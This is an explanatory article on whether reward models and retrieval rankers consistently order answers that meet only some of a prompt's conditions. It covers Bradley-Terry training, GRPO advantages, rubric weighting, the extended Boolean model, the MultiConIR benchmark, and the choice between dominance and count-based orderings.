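# Do Reward Models Rank Partly Correct Answers Consistently? Testing Answers Against Several Conditions

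## What a reward model does with a partly correct answer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model to write answers that score higher. Both uses depend on better answers getting higher scores than worse ones. It is easy to define which answer is better when one is right and the other is wrong, but harder when a prompt sets several conditions and most answers meet only some of them.

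Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn and wants an answer that has exactly three sentences, avoids the word "green" and ends with a question. A short program can check all three conditions. Answer A reads: "In autumn, shorter days prompt a tree to stop making chlorophyll. As that pigment breaks down, the yellow and orange pigments beneath it show through. Some species also make red pigment in the last weeks." Answer B reads: "Leaves look green because of chlorophyll. Have you noticed that it fades in autumn?" Answer A meets the first two conditions but ends with a statement. Answer B meets only the third, because it has two sentences and uses the word "green".

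Answer A meets two conditions and answer B meets one, so counting favours A. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses that count as its ranking principle. A teacher who needs the closing question to start a discussion might still choose B. Answer A does not dominate B, because B meets a condition that A misses, so preferring A needs a justification beyond the list of conditions.

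### Learning a score from pairs

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model marks one of two answers to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. In the standard construction, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train the whole model to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

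The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

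where σ is the logistic function. Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model puts the chance that an annotator would choose A at 69%. Adding ten to both scores would leave that figure unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and certainly does not stand for a number of conditions met. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. Here that penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B.

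A training pair records which answer won but not why. Let C be an answer that meets all three conditions and D one that meets none. The training data records "C over A" and "C over D" in the same way, although A misses one condition and D misses three. Annotators often state how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that most developers keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of the information by requiring a wider gap between the reward model's scores when the annotators' ratings were further apart, such as a margin of 3 for ratings of 5 and 2. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefit shrank with scale.

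How a reward model orders partly correct answers also depends on the pairs it trained on. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, three of which compare answers below the top one. A dataset with one good and one bad answer per prompt may contain no such pairs. A model trained on that dataset still scores A and B, but it has to extrapolate their order, and fluency or length may affect that order as much as which conditions the answers meet.

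### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment in words, and a program extracts the score from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, add a semi-scalar type, which produces both a written critique and a separate number. Their own generative model gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Two partly correct answers can easily tie on such a coarse scale, and one remedy is to sample the assessment several times and add up the scores. With eight samples, the total can range from 8 to 80.

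A scalar model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, but a generative model may not, because its output is sampled. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bradley-Terry formula to this case by drawing several scores for each answer and averaging the logistic function over all combinations of those scores.

A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions for judging. Lambert groups such judges with generative reward models. The boundary is loose, but in practice developers train generative reward models specifically to judge. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. Under that prompt, the model writes a short explanation and then picks the first answer, the second answer, or a tie, so it compares the answers without scoring them.

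Scoring one answer at a time (pointwise) suits a large group of answers, since eight answers need only eight calls. Comparing every pair of those answers needs 28 calls, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. A listwise judge assesses the whole set at once, but Song and colleagues point out that its score for an answer can change when the other answers in the set change.

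Any of these models can score the whole answer or one condition at a time. In whole-answer scoring, one number or one comparison has to cover everything. Condition-by-condition scoring starts from a rubric, a written list of conditions that may carry weights. In the common set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, take as their reference, the judge receives one condition per call, writes a critique and returns true or false. The verdicts then combine into a reward:

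$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of condition k, and $z_k$ is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 if it is false. A condition that describes a fault can have a negative weight, which lowers the reward when the fault is present and does not raise the maximum. With equal weights, answer A gets a reward of 2/3 and answer B gets 1/3. If the closing question has weight 3 and the other conditions have weight 1 each, A gets 2/5 and B gets 3/5. The change in weights reverses the order even though the verdicts stay the same. A single score for the whole answer may contain a similar weighting, but readers can't determine the weights from that score.

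The two approaches also measure different things. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), a method for building training pairs around explicit criteria, applies both to the same answers. One judge is given the criterion in its prompt and rates how well the answer meets it from 1 to 10. A blind judge, which isn't given the criterion, rates general quality on the same scale, including fluency, factual accuracy and coherence. The method uses the two ratings together because neither alone can show both that an answer meets the criterion and that meeting it made the answer better. A polished answer can score well with the blind judge and still miss what the user asked for.

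### Where the order matters: best-of-n selection and GRPO

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model that wrote them. The order of the remaining answers does not affect the result, and some tests of reward models likewise check only which answer comes first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of sets of one acceptable answer and three unacceptable ones, and a model scores a point by placing the acceptable answer first. In the part on precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", one answer satisfies the added constraint and three do not, and the benchmark does not rank those three. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, records preference relations among several answers to each instruction, with about eleven relations over seven answers on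 average.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes a group of answers to a prompt and a reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in the answer. A positive advantage means that the answer scored above the group mean, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

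Answers A to D form a group, and each answer's score is the share of conditions it meets. The right half of the table shows what happens if the reward model swaps A and B.

| Answer | Conditions met | Score | Advantage | Score after swap | Advantage after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| A | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
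| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Best-of-n selection returns C in both cases, so the error doesn't affect its result. Under GRPO, the swap reverses the direction of training for two of the four answers. The model becomes more likely to write answers like B, which have the wrong length and contain the banned word, and less likely to write answers like A.

Swapping C and A, by contrast, would make best-of-n selection return an answer with a missing condition. GRPO would still reinforce both answers, but it would reinforce A more than C. If the group contains no fully correct answer, as can easily happen with a hard prompt, best-of-n selection has to choose among partly correct answers, and swapping A and B then changes which one the user receives.

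GRPO is sensitive to the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 9, 3, 2 and 1 for C, A, B and D correctly rank the answers by number of conditions met, but their mean is 3.75, so training makes A less likely, along with B and D. Scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 produce practically the same advantages as those in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps. If the reward model wrongly scores B a hundredth of a point above A, the update can therefore be as large as for a mistake with a much wider gap. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so small gaps give small updates, although the sign of each advantage stays the same.

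If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore count tied pairs when they compare judges. For example, in a group of eight where six answers share a reward, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties.

### Partly correct, and consistent

So far "partly correct" has meant that an answer meets some conditions and misses others. This is the main sense here, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses it in discussing whether, in training, an answer that satisfies one of two constraints should earn a reward of 0.5 or nothing. An answer can also meet a single condition to a degree. If the prompt asks for three sentences, an answer with four is closer than an answer with twelve, but a true-or-false check fails both. A condition such as "explain the cause clearly" may only make sense as a matter of degree.

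Zhang and colleagues compared the two treatments by having judges mark each condition true or false, or rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the proportion of tied pairs in all eight settings, as expected from a finer scale, but did not always improve accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false judgments in all four settings.

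A judge model's confidence that a response satisfies a condition is easy to confuse with the degree to which the response satisfies it. Fan and colleagues use a score that subtracts the log-probability of "No" from the log-probability of "Yes" when a judge model answers whether a response satisfies a condition. A middling score means that the judge has low confidence in either answer, not that the response satisfies half of the condition, but the two cases look the same once the scores are summed.

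"Consistent" can also mean two things. A model's ranking may agree with an order that someone has justified independently, for example by showing that one answer meets every condition another meets and at least one more. Or the ranking may stay the same when a person repeats the question or presents the answers in a different order. A reward model that always scores B above A is consistent in the second sense on that pair, even if A is the better answer.

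The order of answers in the prompt is a common reason judges contradict themselves. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a test in which judges compared answers with a fixed reference answer on a five-step scale from −2 to +2, then again with the positions swapped. If a judge calls the first answer "much better" (+2) and, after the swap, calls the answer now in first position "slightly better" (+1), half the difference between the verdicts, 0.5, is its preference for the original first answer. Half the sum, 1.5, is its preference for the first position. Over 500 answers, the judge Nemotron's preference for the first position averaged 0.89, while its preference between the answers averaged just −0.07. The calculation simplifies by treating the five verdicts as evenly spaced, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by uneven spacing.

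Repeatability and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues measured repeatability separately from accuracy by giving a judge the same answer and condition five times and counting how often its verdicts agreed. Ratings produced higher agreement than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, so in at least three of the four settings where ratings made gpt-oss-20b less accurate, they also made it more repeatable.

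## Graded relevance: what information retrieval contributes

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to find useful documents in a large collection, worked on the problem of partial matches long before reward models existed. Few documents match every term in a long query, so a search system needs a way to order the rest. One of the oldest methods is coordination-level matching, which ranks documents by how many of the query's terms they contain. For the query "autumn leaf pigment", documents with all three words come first, then those with two, then those with one. The count order applies the same method to answers, ranking them by how many conditions they meet.

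Counting matched terms gives a match on "leaf" the same value as a match on "pigment", although "pigment" narrows the topic far more. Sparck Jones (1972), in *A Statistical Interpretation of Term Specificity and Its Application in Retrieval*, argued that matches on rarer terms should count for more, and reported considerable improvements on three test collections. The usual weight for a term is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. If 1,000 of 10,000 documents contain "autumn", 1,000 contain "leaf" and 10 contain "pigment", the weights in base-10 logarithms are 1, 1 and 3. A document that matches only "pigment" scores 3 and outranks one that matches both "autumn" and "leaf", which scores 2.

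Such weights measure how well a term separates documents, not how much the user cares about it. In search, a term that separates documents well often matters to the user too, because rare words tend to express the point of the query. In a prompt, however, few answers may meet a condition simply because it is awkward to meet, even though the user may care little about it.

### Softening "and"

Most working search systems of the 1980s used Boolean queries, which join terms with "and" and "or". Salton and Voorhees (1985), in *Automatic Assignment of Soft Boolean Operators*, object that for the query "A and B and C" such a system rejects a document containing two of the terms just as it rejects one containing none. Fox, Betrabet and colleagues, in *Extended Boolean Models*, raise the same objection using a document that contains four of five terms, which the user would probably want to see.

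The extended Boolean model, which Salton, Fox and Wu published in 1983, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Let $d_i$ be the weight of term i in the document, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and $a_i$ its weight in the query. For terms joined by "and", the score is

$$\text{sim}_{\text{and}} = 1 - \left[\frac{\sum_i a_i^p\,(1-d_i)^p}{\sum_i a_i^p}\right]^{1/p}$$

The bracket measures how far the document is from the ideal point, where every term is fully present. The parameter p sets how strictly the formula treats "and", from 1 (most lenient) to infinity (fully Boolean). The table applies the formula to the four answers about autumn leaves, using equal weights and replacing terms with conditions.

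| Answer | Conditions met | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

At p = 1, the score is the usual condition-by-condition reward, provided no weight is negative. At p = ∞, it becomes an all-or-nothing reward. Every finite value of p keeps the order C, A, B, D and changes only the gaps between scores.

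With unequal weights, p can also change how answers rank. For example, if three conditions have weights 3, 2 and 2, one answer might miss only the condition with weight 3, while another misses both conditions with weight 2. At p = 1 the first answer scores higher, 0.57 to 0.43, because 3 is less than 2 + 2. At p = 2 the second scores higher, 0.31 to 0.27, because 3² is more than 2² + 2². A developer who raises p to make a reward stricter may therefore unintentionally reorder partly correct answers.

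Salton and Voorhees tested several values of p on four document collections with 194 queries in all. In every collection, p = 1 gave the best average precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, averaged over three levels of recall). The gains over strict Boolean search ranged from 62% to more than 177%. Part of the gain came from fractional term weights rather than leniency. On the CISI collection of papers about documentation, fractional document weights with strict operators improved precision by about 10%. The lenient version (p = 1) improved it by 62%, but it also weighted the query terms. Some individual queries did better at p = 2.

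The Paice model sorts the term weights and takes a weighted average. Fox and colleagues report good results for "and" queries when every position has equal weight, which again gives a plain average. Their Mixed Min and Max model uses only the highest and lowest term weights. With true-or-false verdicts, it would give A and B the same score, since each meets at least one condition and misses at least one. Yet its best precision was 68%, 109% and 195% above strict Boolean search on three collections, close to the extended Boolean model's 79%, 106% and 210%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from including partial matches in the ranking, and less from counting how much of the query they matched.

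Leniency should work better in search than in checking answers, because a query term is a clue to what the user wants. Salton and Voorhees describe a document about remote consoles that strict search rejected because the word "retrieval" appeared in neither its title nor its abstract. With p = 2, it came second out of 1,460. The missing word did not mean that the document lacked the subject. By contrast, an answer that uses the word "green" after the user has banned it has failed a requirement. The retrieval experiments show that a strict "and" discards useful documents, but they do not show how much credit an answer deserves for meeting two requirements out of three.

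### Grades and axioms

Early retrieval evaluations commonly divided documents into relevant and irrelevant. Graded relevance uses several levels instead, and discounted cumulated gain (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) gives a search system a higher score for placing more relevant documents nearer the top of its list. The Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, uses a scale from 0 to 3. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) describes the four levels: a passage rated 3 is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 has some answer that may be unclear or buried, a 1 is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 is unrelated.

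These levels describe kinds of passage, so a 2 does not mean that the passage meets two conditions. Farzi comes closer to condition-by-condition scoring by having a language model grade each passage from 0 to 3 on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit. Either the model then uses these grades to assign an overall label, or a program adds them up and converts the total: 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0. The conversion never reverses the order of two totals, but it can give different totals the same label. A passage graded 3, 3, 3 and 0 gets the same label as one graded 3, 2, 2 and 0, although it is better on two criteria and equal on the others.

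Coarse labels may be good enough for comparing search systems, which is their usual purpose. Farzi notes that language models given a single prompt regularly rank systems almost as humans do, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. But they agree only moderately with annotators on individual labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors on single passages partly cancel out when a system's score averages over many queries. GRPO doesn't benefit from this averaging because it acts on the score of each answer.

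Unlike graded labels, axioms state how a scoring function should order certain pairs of documents, so nobody has to grade each document by hand. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, defined a set of constraints that any reasonable retrieval function should satisfy. One of them favours documents that cover more distinct query terms. For example, suppose a query has two equally rare terms and two documents have equal length. The first document contains one term four times and the other term never, while the second contains each term twice. A function that adds up occurrences scores both at 4. A function that adds the logarithm of one plus each term's count gives less weight to repeated matches, so the second document scores higher, at 2 ln 3 (2.20) compared with ln 5 (1.61) for the first.

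Fang and colleagues checked several retrieval functions against their constraints and found none that satisfied all of them unconditionally. Some functions satisfied a constraint only for certain parameter values and tended to perform poorly outside that range. A function that violated a constraint often showed the corresponding weakness in ordinary performance tests. This is the best argument for testing a scorer on constructed pairs, since failures on these artificial pairs can predict failures elsewhere. The distinct-terms constraint leaves most pairs of documents unordered, because it applies only when the documents differ in coverage and are otherwise equal. Dominance likewise leaves most pairs of partly correct answers unordered.

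### MultiConIR: ten conditions, one edit at a time

*MultiConIR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests neural retrieval models for monotonicity. The language model GPT-4o extracted ten sentences, to serve as conditions, from each of 2,307 records about people, books, films, medical cases and legal cases. It then wrote queries with one to ten of the conditions, and a near-miss version of each sentence. For example, a query about a book on the fraudster Bernie Madoff asks for his connections to the SEC, the American financial regulator. The original text mentions incriminating connections, whereas the edited text mentions no documented communications. Replacing one to ten sentences in this way produces documents that meet nine conditions, eight, and so on down to none.

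The benchmark compares three kinds of model. BM25 is a standard formula based on matching words. Dense retrievers turn the query and the document into separate lists of numbers and measure their similarity. Rerankers process the query and the document together, which takes more computation, so engineers generally use them to reorder a short list.

The first task tests robustness. For a query with k conditions, the model has to score a document that meets all of them above one that misses a single condition. The second task tests monotonicity with the full ten-condition query. If $S(q_{10}, d_k)$ is the score of a document that meets k conditions, the win rate is

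$$WR_{k,k-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(S(q_{10}, d_k) > S(q_{10}, d_{k-1})\big)$$

which is the share of N cases in which the document that meets one more condition scores higher. Anyone who reimplements the test should copy this equation, because the paper's prose gives the inequality in reverse. The third task presents the same ten conditions once as a numbered list and once as running text, and counts how often the order of two neighbouring documents changes. Random scoring would give a win rate of 50% and a flip rate of 50%.

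| Model | Type | Win rate, 1 condition | Win rate, 10 conditions | Average win rate, neighbouring documents | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM-7B | dense retriever | 82.08 | 75.95 | 74.58 | 8.21 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | dense retriever | 80.53 | 68.02 | 72.45 | 9.12 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | dense retriever | 75.05 | 58.12 | 60.36 | 10.06 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | reranker | 91.07 | 56.09 | 72.65 | 20.16 |
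| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | reranker | 87.14 | 44.87 | 58.80 | 33.81 |
| FollowIR-7B | reranker | 83.41 | 43.52 | 54.76 | 28.92 |
| BM25 | word matching | 28.59 | 39.87 | 25.90 | 16.19 |

(All figures are percentages, averaged over the five domains.)

The two bge rerankers beat every other model with one condition, but two of the three rerankers fall below chance with ten. The rerankers lose an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 14 for the nine dense retrievers. GritLM-7B loses six, so the task is possible for a neural model. Rewording the query changes between a fifth and a third of the rerankers' orderings, and a model that changes its order must be wrong for one of the two wordings.

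In the monotonicity task, most models separate documents less reliably as the documents meet more conditions. The win rate for bge-reranker-v2-gemma is 87.98% when a document that meets one condition is compared with one that meets none, but 56.13% when the documents meet ten and nine. GritLM-7B's win rate stays between 72% and 80% across all ten comparisons, which is still far too low for a reliable ranking. If the comparisons were independent, GritLM-7B would put all eleven documents in the right order only about 5% of the time.

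Lu and colleagues also find that the win rates of most dense retrievers rise slightly at the last step, from nine conditions met to ten. They attribute this to contrastive training, which pulls a query towards matching documents and pushes it away from all others, with no intermediate category. A model trained that way should recognise complete matches and complete mismatches best. The explanation is plausible and would apply equally to a reward model trained on one good and one bad answer per prompt, but the evidence for it is weak. Seven of the nine dense retrievers show the rise, which is between one and five points. According to the two equations, this last comparison is the same as the robustness task's comparison with ten conditions, yet the published figures for a single model differ by as much as 6.4 points. The researchers also did not train a model on graded examples to see whether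 the problem went away.

The design also confounds the number of conditions with their position in the query. The document that meets k conditions always meets the first k in the list, so comparing it with the document that meets k − 1 tests only condition k. Comparisons between documents that meet more conditions therefore test conditions that come later in the query. Lu and colleagues examined one reranker's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each word affects the others, and found that later conditions received less of it as the list grew. The rerankers could therefore be failing because of a condition's position rather than the number of conditions. Shuffling the conditions would separate these two explanations.

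### How far to trust the numbers

GPT-4o wrote both the queries and the edits, and BM25's results suggest that this skewed the test. BM25, which does little more than match words, scores the correct document higher in well under half of the cases. Lu and colleagues suspect that the generated text introduced a bias in wording. In an example from their appendix, the query asks for someone who studies "shift work maladaptation". The original document has "maladaptation to shift work", while the edited one repeats the query's phrase exactly. The edit also changes "these disorders include" to "these lifestyle changes address issues like", but a careful reader could argue that the person described still studies the disorders. A reranker that picks the edited document in such a case may have missed the condition, favored the matching words, or interpreted the text reasonably.

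Near-miss wording is still a fair test, since a fluent answer can repeat a prompt's words without following its instructions. For the documents about people, Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the keywords but attach them to something irrelevant, such as a sister who attended the college. They expected this to hurt dense retrievers most, but on ten-condition queries in this domain the dense retrievers scored between 64% and 87%, while the rerankers scored between 9% and 51%.

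Averages also hide wide differences between domains. With ten conditions, FollowIR-7B picks the right document in 85% of the film cases and 5% of the legal ones. Some of the lowest figures may reflect ties, because the win rate counts equal scores as a loss. Ties can arise if the software cuts off a long document before the edited sentence, which makes the two versions identical. After Lu and colleagues padded the documents to 1,024 words, the win rate of bge-reranker-v2-gemma dropped from 66% to 20% between one step of the series and the next. They suggest that longer inputs spread the model's attention more thinly, but a gradual loss of attention would probably not cause such a sudden drop, whereas cut-off documents would explain it. A test of reward models should report ties separately and check that every answer fits within the model's input limit.

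### From retrieval to reward models

At least one group took the axiomatic method from retrieval into preference modelling and documented the connection. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, cite Fang and colleagues among earlier work that used axioms to diagnose and correct retrieval systems, and they apply the approach to the failings of language models. They write down a principle, then construct pairs of answers in which one is better by that principle:

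| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | more upvotes on a question-and-answer site | fewer upvotes |
| Relevance | an answer to the question | an answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | written with relevant sources | written without sources |
| Truthfulness | the original text | the same text with its claims corrupted |
| Relevant grounding | written from relevant passages | written from irrelevant passages |
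| Thoroughness | a merger of the two most upvoted answers | an answer with fewer upvotes than both |

People compared samples of each type, and the researchers dropped any type whose preferred answer won less than 70% of the time. In training, the preferred answer had to beat the rejected one by a margin. For answers with votes, the margin was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so it was 1 for 100 votes against 10, and 0.3 for 20 against 10. For most machine-written pairs, the margin was fixed at 0.25.

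Rosset and colleagues report that a model with about 220 million parameters, trained on such pairs, agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-4 did. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the relevance pairs. On questions from the Stack Exchange sites, a model trained on upvotes alone had a mean reciprocal rank of 31.2, where 100 means a correct answer always comes first and 50 means it always comes second. Adding the relevance pairs raised this to 64.3, and adding the other four principles raised it only to 64.6. For every three or four real answers, the test lists contained about 40 answers to related questions, which is the kind of wrong answer that the relevance pairs teach a model to reject. On WebGPT, a separate set of human comparisons, the small model trained on all six principles reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer.

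The method of building pairs came from retrieval. None of the six principles ranks answers by how many conditions they meet, though thoroughness comes closest. The truthfulness pairs could have supplied a graded series like MultiConIR's, because the language model split each answer into separate claims before corrupting them. It could have corrupted one claim, then two, then three, but the published method uses only an intact and a corrupted version.

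Fan and colleagues rank answers by the same kind of count as coordination-level matching, but this similarity does not show that one method came from the other. Rerankers and reward models have a deeper similarity, in how they work. The preference model of Rosset and colleagues is a cross-encoder, like bge-reranker-v2-m3, and reads the question and the answer as one sequence. If attention to later conditions fades in one, it could fade in the other.

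The size of the effect may differ in reward models. Lu and colleagues tested rerankers with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters that had learned to match passages to queries, and most of the conditions were facts that a passage states or contradicts. A prompt can also demand a length, a format or the absence of a word, which no sentence in the answer states. Reward models are trained on different pairs, in which both answers address the same request. A 56% win rate for a reranker is therefore a reason to run the same test on a reward model, with the order of the conditions shuffled, but it is not an estimate of the result.

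## Deciding which partly correct answer should rank higher

A tester has to decide what the right ranking is before calling a model's ranking wrong. Researchers use several rules to decide this, and the rules often give different rankings for partly correct answers.

Suppose a building manager asks for a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday. The notice must state the hours, name the affected floors, stay under 80 words and explain what to do about the boiler. The table shows five new answers, with 1 for each condition met and 0 for each condition missed.

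| Answer | 1. Hours | 2. Floors | 3. Under 80 words | 4. Boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 1 must always mean something good, so if a condition describes a fault, such as harmful content, Fan and colleagues count it as met when the correct verdict is "No".

### Dominance

One answer dominates another if it meets every condition the other meets and at least one more. A dominates the other four answers, B dominates C and E, and C dominates E. This determines which answer should rank higher in seven of the ten pairs. The other three, B–D, C–D and D–E, all involve D, which explains what to do about the boiler but leaves out the hours.

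Dominance requires no judgement about which conditions matter more. If each condition k has a positive weight $w_k$ and an answer's score is the sum of the weights it earns, the difference between answers X and Y is

$$S_X - S_Y = \sum_{k \text{ met only by } X} w_k \; - \sum_{k \text{ met only by } Y} w_k$$

If X dominates Y, the second sum is empty and X ranks higher whatever the weights are. If each answer meets a condition that the other misses, some weights favour X and others favour Y. Dominance therefore decides exactly those pairs on which all positive weightings agree. Different priorities can't explain a model's error on such a pair, as long as the answers are otherwise equal.

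Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Rank-Based Inference Over Web Databases*, require that when two database records differ on a single attribute and only one matches the query on that attribute, the matching record ranks higher. They call this monotonicity and report that every website they studied satisfied it. The neural rerankers that Lu and colleagues tested often failed a similar requirement, so testers can't assume that a learned scorer meets it.

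However, dominance doesn't test whether a model gives more weight to the conditions that matter more. A model could rank D second, third, fourth or last and still get all seven pairs right, even if the manager cares far more about the boiler than about the word limit. Dominance also orders a smaller share of pairs as prompts set more conditions. Among all possible patterns of partly correct answers, the share falls from 40% with four conditions to 11% with ten. Real answers don't spread evenly over the patterns, so the share in an actual test may differ.

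### Count order and weighted sums

Count order ranks answers by the number of conditions they meet. A scores 4, B scores 3, C and D score 2, and E scores 1. This orders nine of the ten pairs and leaves C and D tied. Fan and colleagues also rank by count, but they test only pairs whose counts differ, so a tie like the one between C and D doesn't affect their measure.

The best argument for counting applies when a tester has no idea which conditions matter more. Each condition then has the same expected weight, so the answer that meets more conditions has the higher expected score. But a tester who counts is judging that the word limit matters as much as the boiler instructions, and the manager may well disagree.

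A weighted sum makes the judgement about how much each condition matters explicit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity, and lists category labels, explicit numbers and learned weights as ways to achieve this. In the example, doubling the weight of condition 4 raises D from 2 points to 3, which puts it above C and level with B. Tripling the weight puts D above B as well. Doubling the weight of condition 1 instead puts C above D and leaves D tied with E. The order within the seven pairs settled by dominance is the same under all of these weights.

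Giving correctness a larger weight than any other condition doesn't guarantee that correct answers rank higher. If correctness has weight 3 and each of four style conditions has weight 1, an incorrect answer with perfect style outscores a correct answer with none, by 4 to 3. To prevent this, the weight for correctness must exceed the combined weight of all the style conditions. The tester also needs a basis for choosing the weights. If the user never stated any priorities, a model marked wrong on B–D may only be weighting the conditions differently from the tester.

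### How the list is split

Counting also depends on how someone divides the prompt into conditions. "State the hours" could be one condition, or two if the start time and end time count separately. If the checklist splits it, C leads D by 3 to 2. If the checklist instead splits the boiler condition into when to switch the boiler off and when to switch it on again, D leads C by 3 to 2, even though neither answer has changed.

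Splitting one condition in two changes the gap between two answers by at most one point, so it can create or break a tie but can't reverse a lead. Splitting it into three can reverse a lead. Suppose the boiler condition also includes whom to call when the boiler won't restart, and D covers all three parts while B covers none. D, which trailed B 3 to 2, now leads 4 to 3. When each answer meets either all the parts of a condition or none, splitting it into n parts has the same effect as multiplying its weight by n.

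Dominance is more stable, because splitting a condition can remove it but never reverse it. In the table, B dominates C. If C told residents when to switch the boiler off but left out the rest of condition 4, it would still fail that condition as a whole. If the condition were then split, C would meet one part that B misses, and neither answer would dominate the other.

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how splitting criteria in medical rubrics changes scores. They replaced each criterion that bundled several items with separate criteria that shared its points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the affected conversations, because answers could now earn partial credit.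 Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because one item no longer earned full credit.

The ranking of the six models Dixit and Hosseini compared did not change, which is reassuring for leaderboards. But each model's score was an average over 512 conversations, and shifts on single answers can cancel out in an average, so the result doesn't show that two answers to one prompt keep their order. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that "at least one of" may be what the rubric's writer meant. In that case, splitting the criterion changes the requirement.

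Deciding what counts as a bundle is itself difficult. Five judge models each flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the HealthBench Professional criteria as bundles. They agreed poorly on which criteria had which faults (average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30), but closely on whether answers met the criteria (0.74 to 0.88).

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) recommends splitting a criterion only if each part can fail while the other parts and the remaining criteria pass. This allows separate criteria for a start time and an end time, but not for "under 80 words" and "under 100 words", because a notice that fails the second always fails the first. The rule prevents double counting but doesn't produce a unique list of criteria, since a date can still be split into a day and a month. A tester who uses count order should therefore fix the list before seeing any scores, and check how many pairs change under another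 reasonable split.

### Essential conditions first

Some conditions matter so much that meeting others shouldn't make up for missing them. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls a criterion essential if an answer must satisfy it to be conceptually sound, and additional if it covers supporting facts or intermediate steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that a weighted sum isn't enough because strong performance on additional criteria can offset a failure on an essential one.

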